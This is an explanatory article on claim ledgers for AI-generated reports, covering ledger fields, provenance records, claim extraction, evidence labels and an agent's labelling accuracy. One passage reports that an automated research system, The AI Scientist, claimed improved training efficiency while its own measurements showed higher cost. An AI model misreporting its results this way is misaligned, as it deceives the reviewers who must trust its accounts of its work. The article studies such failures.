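# Claim ledgers and claim-evidence interfaces: recording support, contradiction and expiry for AI outputs

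## What a claim ledger is and what problem it answers

A claim ledger is a lasting record of the claims in a piece of work, the evidence for and against each claim, and every change in each claim's status. A claim here means one statement that a reader can support or contradict separately from the text around it. Evidence means any source, record, measurement or test result that someone offers for or against a claim. Researchers have proposed claim ledgers mainly for AI outputs such as research reports, literature reviews, draft papers and answers with citations. The claim-evidence interface is the set of fields, links and displays that a person or program uses to get from a claim to its evidence.

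Parts of the idea are much older than language models. Truth maintenance programs recorded which stored beliefs depended on which others, and Toulmin's model of argument separated a claim from its grounds and from the reason those grounds support it.

### One claim as a ledger entry

Suppose an AI system writes a report containing the sentence "Model M solves 62% of benchmark B", where a benchmark is a fixed set of test problems. The figure comes from the log of an evaluation run. It means what it seems to mean only if the benchmark's answer key is right, and nobody has checked the key. An independent team has rerun the evaluation and got 55%. Developers also update models and correct benchmarks, so the figure needs another look whenever M or B changes. (The case is invented.) As a ledger entry it might look like this:

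| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim C1 | Model M solves 62% of benchmark B |
| Evidence for | E1: log of the evaluation run, 62% |
| Evidence against | E2: independent rerun, 55% |
| Assumption | A1: the answer key of B is right |
| Evidence state | Mixed evidence |
| Contradiction state | Open |
| Expiry condition | M or B changes |

An assumption is something the claim depends on that people accept without evidence. The evidence state is a label for how far the recorded evidence supports the claim. The contradiction state records whether the claim conflicts with other claims or evidence, and whether anyone has settled the conflict. The expiry condition is the date, change or event after which somebody must check the claim again before relying on it. If the developer of M releases a new version, C1 becomes stale, meaning that its recorded support no longer matches the current state of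 what it depends on, though the claim may still be true. The entry does not settle whether 62% or 55% is more accurate, but a reader who sees the 62% there also sees the 55%, the unchecked answer key and the expiry condition.

Entries in real projects look fairly similar. *Provenance Before Prose* (2026), which proposes a method for generating statistical reports, prints an entry for a regression analysis in which 10,041 "edges" shrink to 8 after an adjustment for BMI. The entry holds an identifier, a pointer to the analysis step, the numbers, a warning tag for possible circularity, and a field that limits the writing model to cautious wording. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) comes with a ledger of 420 rows, one for each measured cell in its main tables, with fields for the source file, the checker and the status. The program that generates the rows is not allowed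 to mark any of them as verified, so the frozen ledger shows all 420 as unverified. A separate file records a later mechanical check, and independent human sign-off is still outstanding. A ledger row therefore provides a place to record the result of a check, which someone still has to carry out.

### Why citations leave the question open

Claim ledgers are worth the trouble because AI agents can draft claims faster than authors can check whether the evidence supports them, as Chen, Yu and Wang (2026) write in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*. An agent, in this literature, is a language model that plans steps and uses tools such as search engines or code. Reviewers often find the bad claims only after those claims have shaped the manuscript.

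Citations alone do not show that an agent's claims are supported, because a real publication may not support the claim it is cited for. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave agents unsolved biomedical research questions and audited the 4,863 citations they produced. Of these, 0.7% failed to lead to a real publication. Among the rest, 15.9% pointed to a paper that did not support the claim. One agent reported that vaccine efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91%. The figure was roughly right and the agent named the correct trial in its text, but the identifier it attached belonged to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

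The 15.9% figure calls for some caution because a language model did the judging. A second judge from a different model family arrived at 10.6%, and Jeong leaves the comparison with human experts to later work. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automated checkers over the same agent outputs and got rates of unsupported citations from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker. On 208 claim-passage pairs with human labels, the most lenient checker accepted 90% of the good citations but caught only 54% of the bad ones. The strictest caught 97% of the bad ones but accepted only a quarter of the good ones. Most of the rise from 3% to 18% comes from strict checkers rejecting good citations. Unsupported citations are a real problem on any of these counts, but a percentage means very little unless the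 checker is named.

### The argument for claim-level auditability

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general argument about "deep research agents", systems that search the literature, run experiments or analyses and write up the results. It argues that once reports become easy to generate, auditing them becomes the bottleneck. The main danger shifts from isolated factual errors to scientific-looking text whose links between claims and evidence are weak, missing or misleading.

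Rasheed and colleagues' central case is The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that automates machine-learning research. In this case, it tried to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Accuracy rose, but the number of arithmetic operations also rose by 23% and running time by 18%. The manuscript nevertheless reported improved training efficiency. Independent evaluators found the mismatch by reading code and logs for hours, an effort that Rasheed and colleagues compare to redoing the research. The measurements existed, but the system had no recorded link between the word "efficiency" in the manuscript and the measurement that contradicted it.

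Under the resulting definition, a research agent is auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them, using only the agent's output, a structured record of how sources lead to claims, and the cited sources. An agent is not auditable if reviewers must rerun experiments or reconstruct its reasoning from logs. The structured record is a graph with three types of node: sources (with the excerpt and the time of retrieval), reasoning steps (with the type of inference and the model that made it) and claims. Typed links such as "supports" and "contradicts" connect the nodes, and each "supports" link has a strength between 0 and 1. Four measures build on this graph.

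| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to sources, divided by all claims |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source entails the claim above a set threshold, divided by all citations |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the system reports, divided by all conflicts between those sources |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim, over a sample of claims |

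Separating coverage from soundness is useful because Jeong's eye study would count towards coverage but against soundness. Coverage is much easier to measure, since a program can count complete paths, while soundness needs a judge of entailment, and the results of Goo and colleagues suggest that the score will vary with the choice of judge. Contradiction transparency covers only the sources the agent retrieved, so an agent that never found the 55% rerun of benchmark B would not score lower for omitting it. Rasheed and colleagues propose counting the steps and sources in a claim's path as a simple proxy for audit effort, but this would give one long, difficult paper the same weight as one short table.

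The definition also refers to verifying that a claim is correct, but the permitted materials can only establish whether the evidence on file supports it. Whether the claim is true can depend on evidence that nobody has filed. With the report, the graph and the evaluation log, a reviewer of claim C1 could confirm in a minute that the log gives 62%. The doubt about C1 came from a rerun, which is the kind of laborious work the definition is meant to make unnecessary.

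Rasheed and colleagues answer four objections in their perspective paper, *From Fluent to Verifiable*. The first is that bigger models will solve the problem. They reply that a reader needs to know which source supports which claim even when every claim is right, which seems correct however good models become. The second is that logs are enough. They reply with the example of The AI Scientist, whose logs recorded what ran, but evaluators still had to work out why the system interpreted the results as it did. Their answers on expense and delay are weaker. They cite work in which graph-shaped memory made agents cheaper and more successful at tasks, but task success does not measure how long an audit takes. They also estimate that automated graph checks take milliseconds per claim, but report no measurement. In their illustration of retrieval-augmented generation (letting a model look up documents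 before it answers), all three ratios rise to 1.0 once the reasoning is explicit, but this is a worked example, not an experimental result. The paper makes a good case that claim-evidence links are worth recording, but leaves open how much checking time they save.

### Citation, log, provenance, ledger, graph

Much of the confusion in this area comes from assuming that any record of an AI system's work shows whether its claims are supported. The case of model M shows how five records differ.

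| Record | In the example | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A link from the sentence to the evaluation log | Where to look |
| Activity log | Commands, times and outputs of the run | What happened, in order |
| Provenance record | The run used M and B and produced the log; a named team carried it out | Where the log came from and who answers for it |
| Claim ledger | The entry for C1 | How the claim stands and when to check it again |
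| Argument graph | The log supports C1, given the answer key; the rerun attacks C1 | Why the evidence counts for or against the claim |

Provenance is the recorded history of where an item came from and what produced it. The World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-DM* (2013) is a data model that provides a standard vocabulary for provenance, with three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a chart or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent is anyone or anything that bears responsibility, such as a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so the term is broader here than in AI. Relations connect these types: an activity *used* an entity, and an entity *was generated by* an activity, *was derived from* another entity, or *was attributed to* an agent.

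W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of Betty, a blogger who reads a newspaper article headed "Crime rises in cities" and suspects an error in its chart. She learns from the provenance record that the chart came from a government dataset, which Derek, acting on behalf of a chart company, had combined with a list of regions. She now knows whom to ask and which data to examine, but she still has to judge for herself whether the data support the headline.

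PROV deliberately leaves that judgement out. It distinguishes use from derivation but does not specify when a derivation holds. If a painter mixes a colour and never puts it on the canvas, the activity used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of record-keeping for AI agents, goes further and separates influence from support. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. Even a perfect record of everything that influenced a sentence would therefore not show whether the sentence has any support.

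Xia and Wang (2026), in *ResearchLoop*, make the same point about experiment-tracking software. A command can run and produce a table that doesn't support the manuscript's claim. They therefore keep a claim ledger, which they define as a registry of each claim's status and scope, with statuses such as planned, admitted, blocked and contradicted. They keep it outside the AI system's own conversation, because inside it the system could rewrite the entries, lose them when the session ends, or leave no history of who changed what. That history is much of what a ledger adds. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) keeps withdrawn claims on its ledger with their replacements, so that an old number cannot be reused in a draft as a finding.

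An argument graph is a network whose nodes are claims, assumptions, evidence and warrants (the reasons a piece of evidence counts as support). Its links show support or attack. A ledger can contain an argument graph or be kept alongside one. The graph shows how the case for a claim is structured, and the ledger records the claim's standing over time. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) describes a design for regulated decisions, such as eligibility for public benefits, that also separates the graph from the provenance record. A second store, in PROV format, holds the model version, prompt template and human edits behind each node.

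### Unsettled names and young evidence

Nobody has standardised the names. Moghaddam's second store is a "provenance ledger". In *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), a ledger is a factual summary of an agent's actions for a later monitor to read, and in *ContractRL* (2026), an "evidence ledger" is a frozen trace of tool calls. Neither of these last two is a claim ledger in the sense used for C1. Graphs that do connect evidence to claims are called a "research graph" in *EviGraph* (2026), an "evidence graph" in *VeriGraph* (2026) and an "argument graph" in *GroundWork* (2026). Wang and colleagues find that even a single retrieved passage is described differently across fields. Attribution researchers treat it as evidence, retrieval system builders as context, and people in security as a possible source of contamination. A proposal's fields and links are therefore a better guide to what it does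 than its title.

Most proposals specifically for AI systems are preprints from 2026, and designers have usually tested their own systems. Related work on agent records is somewhat better established. Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works, of which 51 had passed peer review, 17 were unrefereed preprints and 3 were standards or specifications. The preprints are concentrated in work on monitoring and controlling running agents, and Wang and colleagues advise discounting conclusions in that area more heavily than conclusions about linking claims to retrieved sources.

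## Splitting an output into claims that can be checked

A person or program must first turn the text into ledger entries. The five steps are to select the statements that evidence could settle, resolve ambiguous wording, restore context from neighbouring sentences, split compound statements, and give each claim an identifier. Mistakes at this stage are hard to catch later, because a checker can judge a distorted claim correctly without testing what the original sentence said.

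### One compound sentence

Suppose the sentence about model M originally read: "In March the new model solved an impressive 62% of benchmark B and 48% of benchmark D with five attempts per problem." (This version is invented too.)

Selection drops "impressive", which no measurement could confirm. Resolving ambiguity takes more work. "The new model" means M if an earlier sentence introduces M, and the report's date supplies the year for "March". The phrase "with five attempts per problem" might apply to both benchmarks or only to D. If the methods paragraph gives five attempts as the rule for every run, it applies to both. If nothing in the report settles the matter, choosing a reading would be guesswork. Once the extractor has written these details into the sentence, it can split it into two claims that make sense on their own:

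- C2: In March 2026, model M solved 62% of benchmark B with five attempts per problem.
- C3: In March 2026, model M solved 48% of benchmark D with five attempts per problem.

A careless split produces "Model M solves 62% of benchmark B", which is claim C1 in the earlier ledger entry. It omits the fact that the model had five attempts at each problem. Suppose the independent team that got 55% allowed only one attempt. Their result would count against C1 but would not contradict C2, so the open conflict in the ledger would be caused by the careless split rather than by a disagreement between the two evaluations.

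Real extractors also make the mistake of changing a sentence's meaning when they shorten or split it. Microsoft's *Claimify*, a post introducing an extraction system of that name, gives the example of a sentence saying that the World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers when member countries break their obligations. Shortened to "The World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers", the claim would probably fail a fact-check, because plenty of evidence shows that the organisation works to reduce barriers. Another sentence names cars and trucks together as the largest source of greenhouse gases from transport. Splitting it into one claim that cars are the largest source and another that trucks are makes both wrong.

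### How Claimify extracts claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, which takes a question and an answer, splits the answer into sentences and adds some neighbouring sentences to each as context. A language model then processes them in three stages.

In the selection stage, the model discards sentences with nothing verifiable, cuts the unverifiable parts from mixed sentences, and keeps the rest whole. In the disambiguation stage, it looks for words with an unclear reference ("they", "next year") and for grammar that allows several readings. It may resolve an ambiguity only if a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning. In the decomposition stage, it writes out the separate claims and puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".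 In a ledger, the brackets would show a reviewer which words the model added.

If Claimify cannot resolve an ambiguity, it drops the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. This happened to between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences, depending on the model. In one case, an AI-written answer reported a U.N. finding that contaminated water had made people ill in Derna, Libya, "highlighting the need for improved water management". Claimify could not determine whether the remark about water management came from the U.N. or the writer, so it extracted nothing, not even the checkable finding about illness. Dropping the sentence is reasonable in a fact-checking tool, which should not mark a writer down for something they may not have meant, but in a ledger it leaves a statement in the report with no entry.

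*Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (Razeghi, 2026) proposes keeping such cases in an "ambiguity register". Each item would point to the unclear passage and give at least two readings of it. Later claims that depend on one reading would carry a label saying so. This seems a better fit for a ledger, though the paper is conceptual and does not test the register.

Restoring context can also add detail that the original did not contain. The same answer mentioned that Afghanistan and Sudan had faced challenges similar to Libya's. Claimify turned this into six claims, including that Sudan had experienced challenges related to contaminated water. The original did not specify which of Libya's problems the other countries shared.

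### What the Claimify evaluation found

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. Three annotators, one of them an author, labelled the 6,490 sentences, and 63% contained a factual claim. The main comparison measured Claimify against three other extraction systems (VeriScore, SAFE and DnD) on three properties, with all four running on a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

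Entailment means that a claim must be true if its source text is true. Coverage means that the claims include what is verifiable in a sentence and leave out what isn't. In "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a good extractor captures the numbers of stars and stripes and leaves out "iconic". The third property is that a claim keeps the context it needs. Metropolitansky and Larson test this by writing a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, searching the web for evidence on both versions, and comparing the verdicts. Missing context counts as a fault only if it affects the verdict or the evidence behind it.

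| System | Claims entailed by the source | Verifiable elements captured | Unverifiable elements kept out | Claims passing the context test (Google / Bing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% / 80.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% / 79.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% / 78.7% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% / 78.6% |

Claimify's main advantage is its coverage. VeriScore misses nearly half of the verifiable content, while SAFE and DnD fail to filter out most of the opinion. Claimify still misses about one in eight verifiable elements. The coverage figures also exclude the 19% of sentences where the language model and the annotators disagreed about whether there was anything to check, which may well be the harder ones.

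The systems score within about two points of each other on preserving context, and with Bing the difference between Claimify and VeriScore is not statistically significant. Roughly a fifth of Claimify's claims fail this test. With Google, 11.5% got a different verdict from the fuller version of the claim. For another 7.9%, the search found support for both versions, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "Miller has been described as an architect", cut from a sentence about the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A search could confirm it with a page about a Miller who designs buildings.

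Removing the selection stage lowered the combined coverage score (macro F1) the most, from 83.7 to 54.4. Removing the disambiguation stage lowered it to 75.9. Neither change significantly affected the results of the context test, so the disambiguation stage does not seem to be what preserves context.

These are the developers' own results on one dataset, and language models did most of the judging. The developers also checked samples by hand and disagreed with the model's entailment label on five of 80 claims. They point out that Claimify may accept "The unemployment rate decreased in California", which gives no time period, because it contains no ambiguous phrase. This weakness matters more for a ledger than for a one-off fact-check, because without a time period nobody can tell when the claim needs checking again.

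### How far to split

Splitting an output too far, or in the wrong places, makes it harder to judge the evidence. Metropolitansky and Larson do not score systems on whether their claims are as small as possible, because splitting has no natural stopping point. For example, a claim about a plastic bag ban in California can be split until one of the pieces is "California exists".

Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, measured this cost. Their title refers to cases where a fact-checking system correctly labels a claim as supported but cites a passage that does not establish it. (They use "warrant" for the cited passage itself, not for the reason it counts as support.) They compared three ways of checking a claim:

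- Direct prompting: the model reads the claim and the evidence and gives a verdict with a cited passage.
- Naive decomposition: the model divides the claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, looks for a passage on each part that applies, and combines the results.
- SIFT, their own method: the model does the same, then goes back to the evidence with the full claim. It changes the verdict to "supported" if a quoted passage supports the claim as a whole, and withdraws that verdict if a passage contradicts it.

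They ran all three with three small open models on four datasets. Naive decomposition was less accurate than direct prompting in ten of the twelve combinations. The largest drop came with Gemma2-9B on FEVER, a set of mostly short factual claims, where accuracy fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. SIFT raised it to 78.7%. Across the ten combinations, SIFT recovered 53.2% of the lost accuracy. The benefit depended heavily on the model, and by the paper's figures, Llama3.1-8B regained only about a fifth of its loss.

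Direct prompting often reached the right label but cited poor evidence. On DP, a dataset that requires combining several documents, Llama3.1-8B was 67.4% accurate when prompted directly, but an automatic entailment model found that only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts cited a passage that established the claim. With SIFT, accuracy was 53.8%, but 68.1% of "supported" verdicts cited such a passage. Dey and Collomosse checked the entailment model against human labels on two of the datasets, and the labels agreed with 97.8% of the citations it accepted. That check used clean evidence sentences chosen by people, and there is no such check for DP.

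The fixed list of questions seems to be the main problem. A short claim has no "why" or "how", and forcing it into those slots produces fragments that mean little by themselves. When Dey and Collomosse instead let the model split each claim into as many facts as it contained, the largest loss against direct prompting was 7.4 points, and Gemma2-9B on FEVER rose to 93.3%. Going back to the full claim helped less with this method. Accuracy rose slightly in most combinations, but the share of well-supported verdicts fell in eleven of twelve.

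Combining separate checks can also produce a false result, which Dey and Collomosse call patchwork aggregation. One log might show M scoring 62% on benchmark B in January with a single attempt, and another might show M running a different benchmark in March with five attempts. Every detail of C2 would then have a source, but neither log would support C2 itself. A ledger should therefore keep the original sentence with each claim, and whoever checks the evidence should compare it with the whole claim.

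### What the claim record contains

Scientists had a format for single claims well before language models wrote reports. *The anatomy of a nanopublication* (2010) set out a way to publish one scientific statement with its context, so that others could find it and credit its source. A nanopublication has three parts: an assertion, its provenance and publication information. In *Provenance-Centered Dataset of Drug-Drug Interactions* (2015), the assertion states an interaction between drugs, the provenance records where that statement came from or how it was derived, and the publication information records who created the nanopublication and when.

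Two recent proposals for AI systems record more about a claim's status. Razeghi's provenance ledger is meant for interpretive work such as law, where an answer depends on the rules of interpretation in force. Each entry therefore records the "horizon" that applied, a versioned statement of the system's sources, scope and assumptions. *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (Miracle, Georgiou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a store for the conclusions an organisation draws from its emails, reports and conversations.

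| | Nanopublication | Razeghi's ledger | Miracle and colleagues' Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Assertion in machine-readable form | Text of one small claim | Proposition in ordinary language |
| Identifier | Web address with a code computed from the content | Claim identifier | Stable identity |
| Support | How the assertion came about | Location of each supporting passage | One or more justifications, each a set of items that together suffice |
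| Assumptions | No separate part | Version of the horizon | List of preconditions that lack evidence |
| Status | No separate part | Supported, uncertain, unsupported or extrapolation | Proposed, accepted, contested, retracted or superseded |
| Rewording | New nanopublication linked to the old one | Edited claim keeps its citations or has them rechecked | New Claim that supersedes the old one |

None of these formats has a dedicated field for contrary evidence, although Miracle and colleagues link conflicting claims. Razeghi's status labels describe the evidence, while those of Miracle and colleagues describe the organisation's current view of the claim.

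The two proposals also define a claim differently. For Razeghi, a claim should be small enough that a single passage can settle it. Miracle and colleagues call that kind of statement a Signal and reserve the word Claim for a conclusion that no single source establishes. In their example, four Signals record that a foundation funds climate programmes, that a consortium works in several Kenyan counties, that the organisation knows the consortium, and that county governments control part of the implementation. The Claim is that partnering with the consortium may be the best route to the foundation's programme. Razeghi's ledger would have to label this an extrapolation. A ledger for research reports needs both kinds of entry, because a report's main conclusions usually rest on several sources, and a reviewer has to check both the sources and the step from them to the conclusion. It is unknown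 whether either design would make that check more reliable. Razeghi reports no tests, and the main results of Miracle and colleagues concern how well their system ranks search results.

### Why a reworded claim needs a new entry

Suppose a reviewer edits the existing entry for C1 to add the five attempts it left out. The rerun that got 55% is still listed as evidence against the claim, although it doesn't contradict the new wording. Strengthening a cautious claim is worse, because the label "supported" stays attached to wording that nobody has checked. Razeghi's ledger allows this, since an edited claim may inherit its citations. Editing an entry also changes its meaning for anyone who relied on it earlier.

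It is safer to enter C2 as a new claim that supersedes C1. C1 stays in the ledger with its original wording and evidence, and the reviewer rechecks both evaluations against C2. Miracle and colleagues build this into their design, where a Claim's wording never changes but its status can. A revised Claim normally starts again as "proposed". Searches leave out the superseded version by default, but a reader can still reach it from its successor. If the link between the two turns out to be a mistake, deleting it returns the old Claim to whatever status its evidence and history justify.

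Nanopublications enforce the same rule through their identifiers. They were meant to be unchangeable from the start, but according to *Nanopublications* (2018), this was technically guaranteed only later, when identifiers included a cryptographic hash, a code computed from the content. Editing the content changes the code, so an edited version cannot pass as the original. *A Unified Nanopublication Model for Effective and User-Friendly Access to the Elements* (2020) explains that any change therefore creates a new nanopublication linked to the previous one. A July 2023 example in the registry of Knowledge Pixels (2023) includes its creator, time, licence and signature, along with a "supersedes" link to the earlier version. Later judgements also need their own entries, and *Nanopublication-Based Semantic Publishing and Reviewing* (2022) notes that a review can itself be a nanopublication.

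New evidence for a claim does not require a new entry if the wording is unchanged. Miracle and colleagues' design adds the evidence to the existing claim as another justification. Style corrections are harder to handle. Under a strict rule that any change in wording creates a new entry, even fixing a spelling mistake does so, and someone has to confirm that the old evidence still applies.

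## Evidence state: labelling how far a claim is supported

Once a claim has its own entry, somebody compares it with the evidence on file and records the result as the evidence state. The result depends on the evidence as well as the claim, so one ledger can list a claim as "supported" while another, with fewer sources, lists the same claim as "missing evidence". Most designs use a short list of labels from automated fact-checking, and some use a number.

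### The main label sets

The three-label set goes back to *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 claims made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information. "Refuted" and "not enough information" call for different work. Suppose claim C1 is that model M solves 62% of benchmark B. If the ledger holds no evaluation of M on B, the claim's author should look for evidence. If the only log on file shows 40%, the author should correct the claim.

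C1 currently fits none of the three labels well, because one log shows 62% and a rerun shows 55%. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) collected 4,568 claims that fact-checking organisations had examined, and added a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". This label covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out important context.

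*CLIMATE-FEVER* (Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2020) has a similar label, "disputed", but assigns it by rule. Annotators voted on five Wikipedia sentences for each of 1,535 climate claims from the internet, and the majority vote decided each sentence's label. A claim is disputed if at least one sentence supports it and at least one refutes it.

| Evidence on file | FEVER | AVeriTeC | CLIMATE-FEVER | Evidence-ledger study (Chen and colleagues) |
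|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establishes the claim | Supported | Supported | Supports | Supports |
| Conflicts with the claim | Refuted | Refuted | Refutes | Contradicts |
| Does not settle it | Not enough information | Not enough evidence | Not enough information | Missing evidence |
| Points both ways | No label | Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | Disputed | Mixed evidence |

The labels in the bottom row differ slightly in meaning. AVeriTeC's label covers an accurate statistic that misleads through missing context, even if no source disputes the figure. CLIMATE-FEVER's label requires only one contrary sentence among five. A ledger that uses "mixed evidence" should therefore define the term. Claims about what an agent did may also need an "undecidable" label for cases that the available records cannot settle.

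People also disagree about these labels. Researchers measure agreement with coefficients where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. FEVER's annotators reached 0.68 and AVeriTeC's 0.62, but CLIMATE-FEVER's reached only 0.33 on individual sentences. The three datasets use different coefficients, so the comparison is rough.

### Scores, and two ways to reach 0.5

Some designs score support from 0 to 1, as Rasheed and colleagues do for the links in their graph. A reviewer can then sort claims from weakest to strongest, but a score of 0.5 might mean either that there is strong evidence both for and against a claim or that nobody has any evidence.

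Subjective logic keeps these cases apart. An "opinion" about a claim, as defined by Jøsang, in *Belief Calculus*, has three parts that always sum to 1: belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u). A fourth number, the base rate (a), is the probability somebody would give the claim before seeing any evidence. The expected probability E combines them:

b + d + u = 1

E = b + a × u

The three parts can be calculated from the amount of evidence for the claim (r) and against it (s):

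b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Jøsang's example is an urn with unknown proportions of red and black balls. Before anyone draws a ball, r and s are both 0, so uncertainty is 1. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected probability of red is 0.5. If an observer draws seven red balls and one black one, belief rises to 0.7 and disbelief to 0.1, while uncertainty falls to 0.2. The expected probability becomes 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. The table adds two balanced cases.

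| Evidence for / against | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 / 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 8 / 8 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| 7 / 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.8 |

The first three rows have the same expected probability, but a reviewer should treat them differently. If there is no evidence on file, the reviewer should search for some. If there are eight items on each side, a ninth probably won't help much, and the reviewer needs to find out why the sources disagree. *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) calls uncertainty from a lack of evidence "vacuity" and uncertainty from conflicting evidence "dissonance". *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) also treats the distinction as fundamental, separating claims that are equally provable and disprovable from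 claims that are completely uncertain.

The formulas need inputs that a ledger may not have, so someone has to choose them. One is the constant 2, which *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) calls the prior weight. The higher it is, the more slowly uncertainty falls as evidence comes in. With a weight of 10, the eight draws from the urn would leave uncertainty at 0.56 instead of 0.2. Another is the base rate, which alone determines the expected probability when there is no evidence. If a team sets it at 0.9 because most of its past claims held up, a new claim with no evidence also gets 0.9. Anyone who displays the expected probability should therefore display the uncertainty next to it.

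Counting evidence is even harder, because ten articles that repeat one press release are not ten independent items, and a careful rerun may deserve more weight than several passing mentions. A score based on many items also changes slowly. A claim with 80 items for it and none against has an expected probability of 0.988, and one contrary result lowers it only to 0.976, even if that result is a decisive counterexample. For most ledgers, a label with a list of the items on each side seems more useful than a score calculated from guessed inputs.

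### How well an AI agent assigned the labels

*Evidence-Ledger Adjudication*, by Chen and colleagues, reports the most direct test of labelling in a claim ledger. They combined 500 claims from AVeriTeC, all 1,535 from CLIMATE-FEVER, and 300 from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims with cited abstracts. An AI agent received each claim with a packet of evidence and returned one of the four labels, a confidence score, a short rationale and a flag. Claims labelled "supports" are flagged as able to stay in the draft, and all others are flagged for return to the author. The agent did not see the datasets' own labels, which Chen and colleagues used only for scoring.

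The agent matched the dataset label on 1,579 of 2,335 claims, an accuracy of 0.676. Results varied a lot by label.

| Dataset label | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts | 81% (502 of 622 claims) | 78% | 0.792 |
| Supports | 67% (605 of 900 claims) | 79% | 0.725 |
| Missing evidence | 69% (428 of 621 claims) | 53% | 0.599 |
| Mixed evidence | 23% (44 of 192 claims) | 39% | 0.289 |

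For each label, precision is the share of the agent's uses that were right, recall is the share of true cases it found, and F1 combines the two. Macro-F1, the plain average of the four F1 scores, is 0.601. It gives the 192 mixed cases as much weight as the 900 supported ones.

The agent found fewer than one in four of the claims with mixed evidence. The precision figures imply that it used the label "mixed evidence" only about 113 times and "missing evidence" about 808 times. "Missing evidence" was correct for only 621 claims, and nearly half of the agent's uses of it were wrong.

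Accuracy was 84% on AVeriTeC and 85% on SciFact, but 59% on CLIMATE-FEVER, which supplies about two thirds of all the claims. Some of the errors on CLIMATE-FEVER may come from the dataset itself, because its annotators often disagreed and each sentence had only 2.4 voters on average. CLIMATE-FEVER also supplies roughly four in five of the mixed cases, so the F1 of 0.289 mostly measures whether the agent's reading matches a rule applied to the annotators' votes, and a reading that doesn't match isn't always wrong.

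The test was easier than real use in one respect. For CLIMATE-FEVER, Chen and colleagues used the human annotations to choose which sentences went into each packet, then removed the annotations. Someone using a ledger on a new report would have to find the relevant passages without that help. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent's underlying model may have seen some of the answers in training, because the datasets are public.

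### What the flags mean for a reviewer

A labelling error changes who reads the claim only when the agent confuses "supports" with one of the other three labels. If the agent labels a mixed case "contradicts", the claim is still flagged and goes back to the author, but the ledger records the wrong reason.

The agent flagged 1,270 of the 1,435 claims (88.5%) that the dataset labelled contradicts, missing evidence or mixed evidence. It also flagged 295 of the 900 supported claims (32.8%). The absence of a flag implies that a claim is supported, but 165 of the 770 unflagged claims (21%) were not. Of those 165, 133 came from CLIMATE-FEVER.

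These shares depend heavily on how many claims are faulty to begin with. In the benchmark 61% were, which would be very high for a report. Suppose instead that a report has 1,000 claims, 10% of them faulty, and that the agent's two rates stay the same. The agent would flag about 89 of the 100 faulty claims and 295 of the 900 sound ones. The author would get 384 flags, 77% of them on sound claims. Of the 616 claims without a flag, 11 would be faulty, or about 2%.

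| Claims that are faulty | Claims flagged | Flagged claims that are sound | Unflagged claims that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (the benchmark) | 67% | 19% | 21% |
| 16% | 42% | 66% | 3% |
| 10% | 38% | 77% | 2% |

The 16% row is close to the share of citations that did not support their claim in Jeong's audit of research agents, so the lower rows probably reflect ordinary use better than the benchmark does.

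If 10% of claims are faulty, the flags would still save work. The author would check about four claims for each fault found, compared with ten when reading everything, and would find 89% of the faults. But three out of four flags would be on sound claims, so the author may start dismissing them without looking. Chen and colleagues did not test the flags with authors. There is also little reason to expect the two rates to stay fixed. The agent flagged 96% of the problem claims from AVeriTeC and 85% of those from CLIMATE-FEVER, and the rates for a new report could fall outside that range.

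### Whether the ledger made the difference

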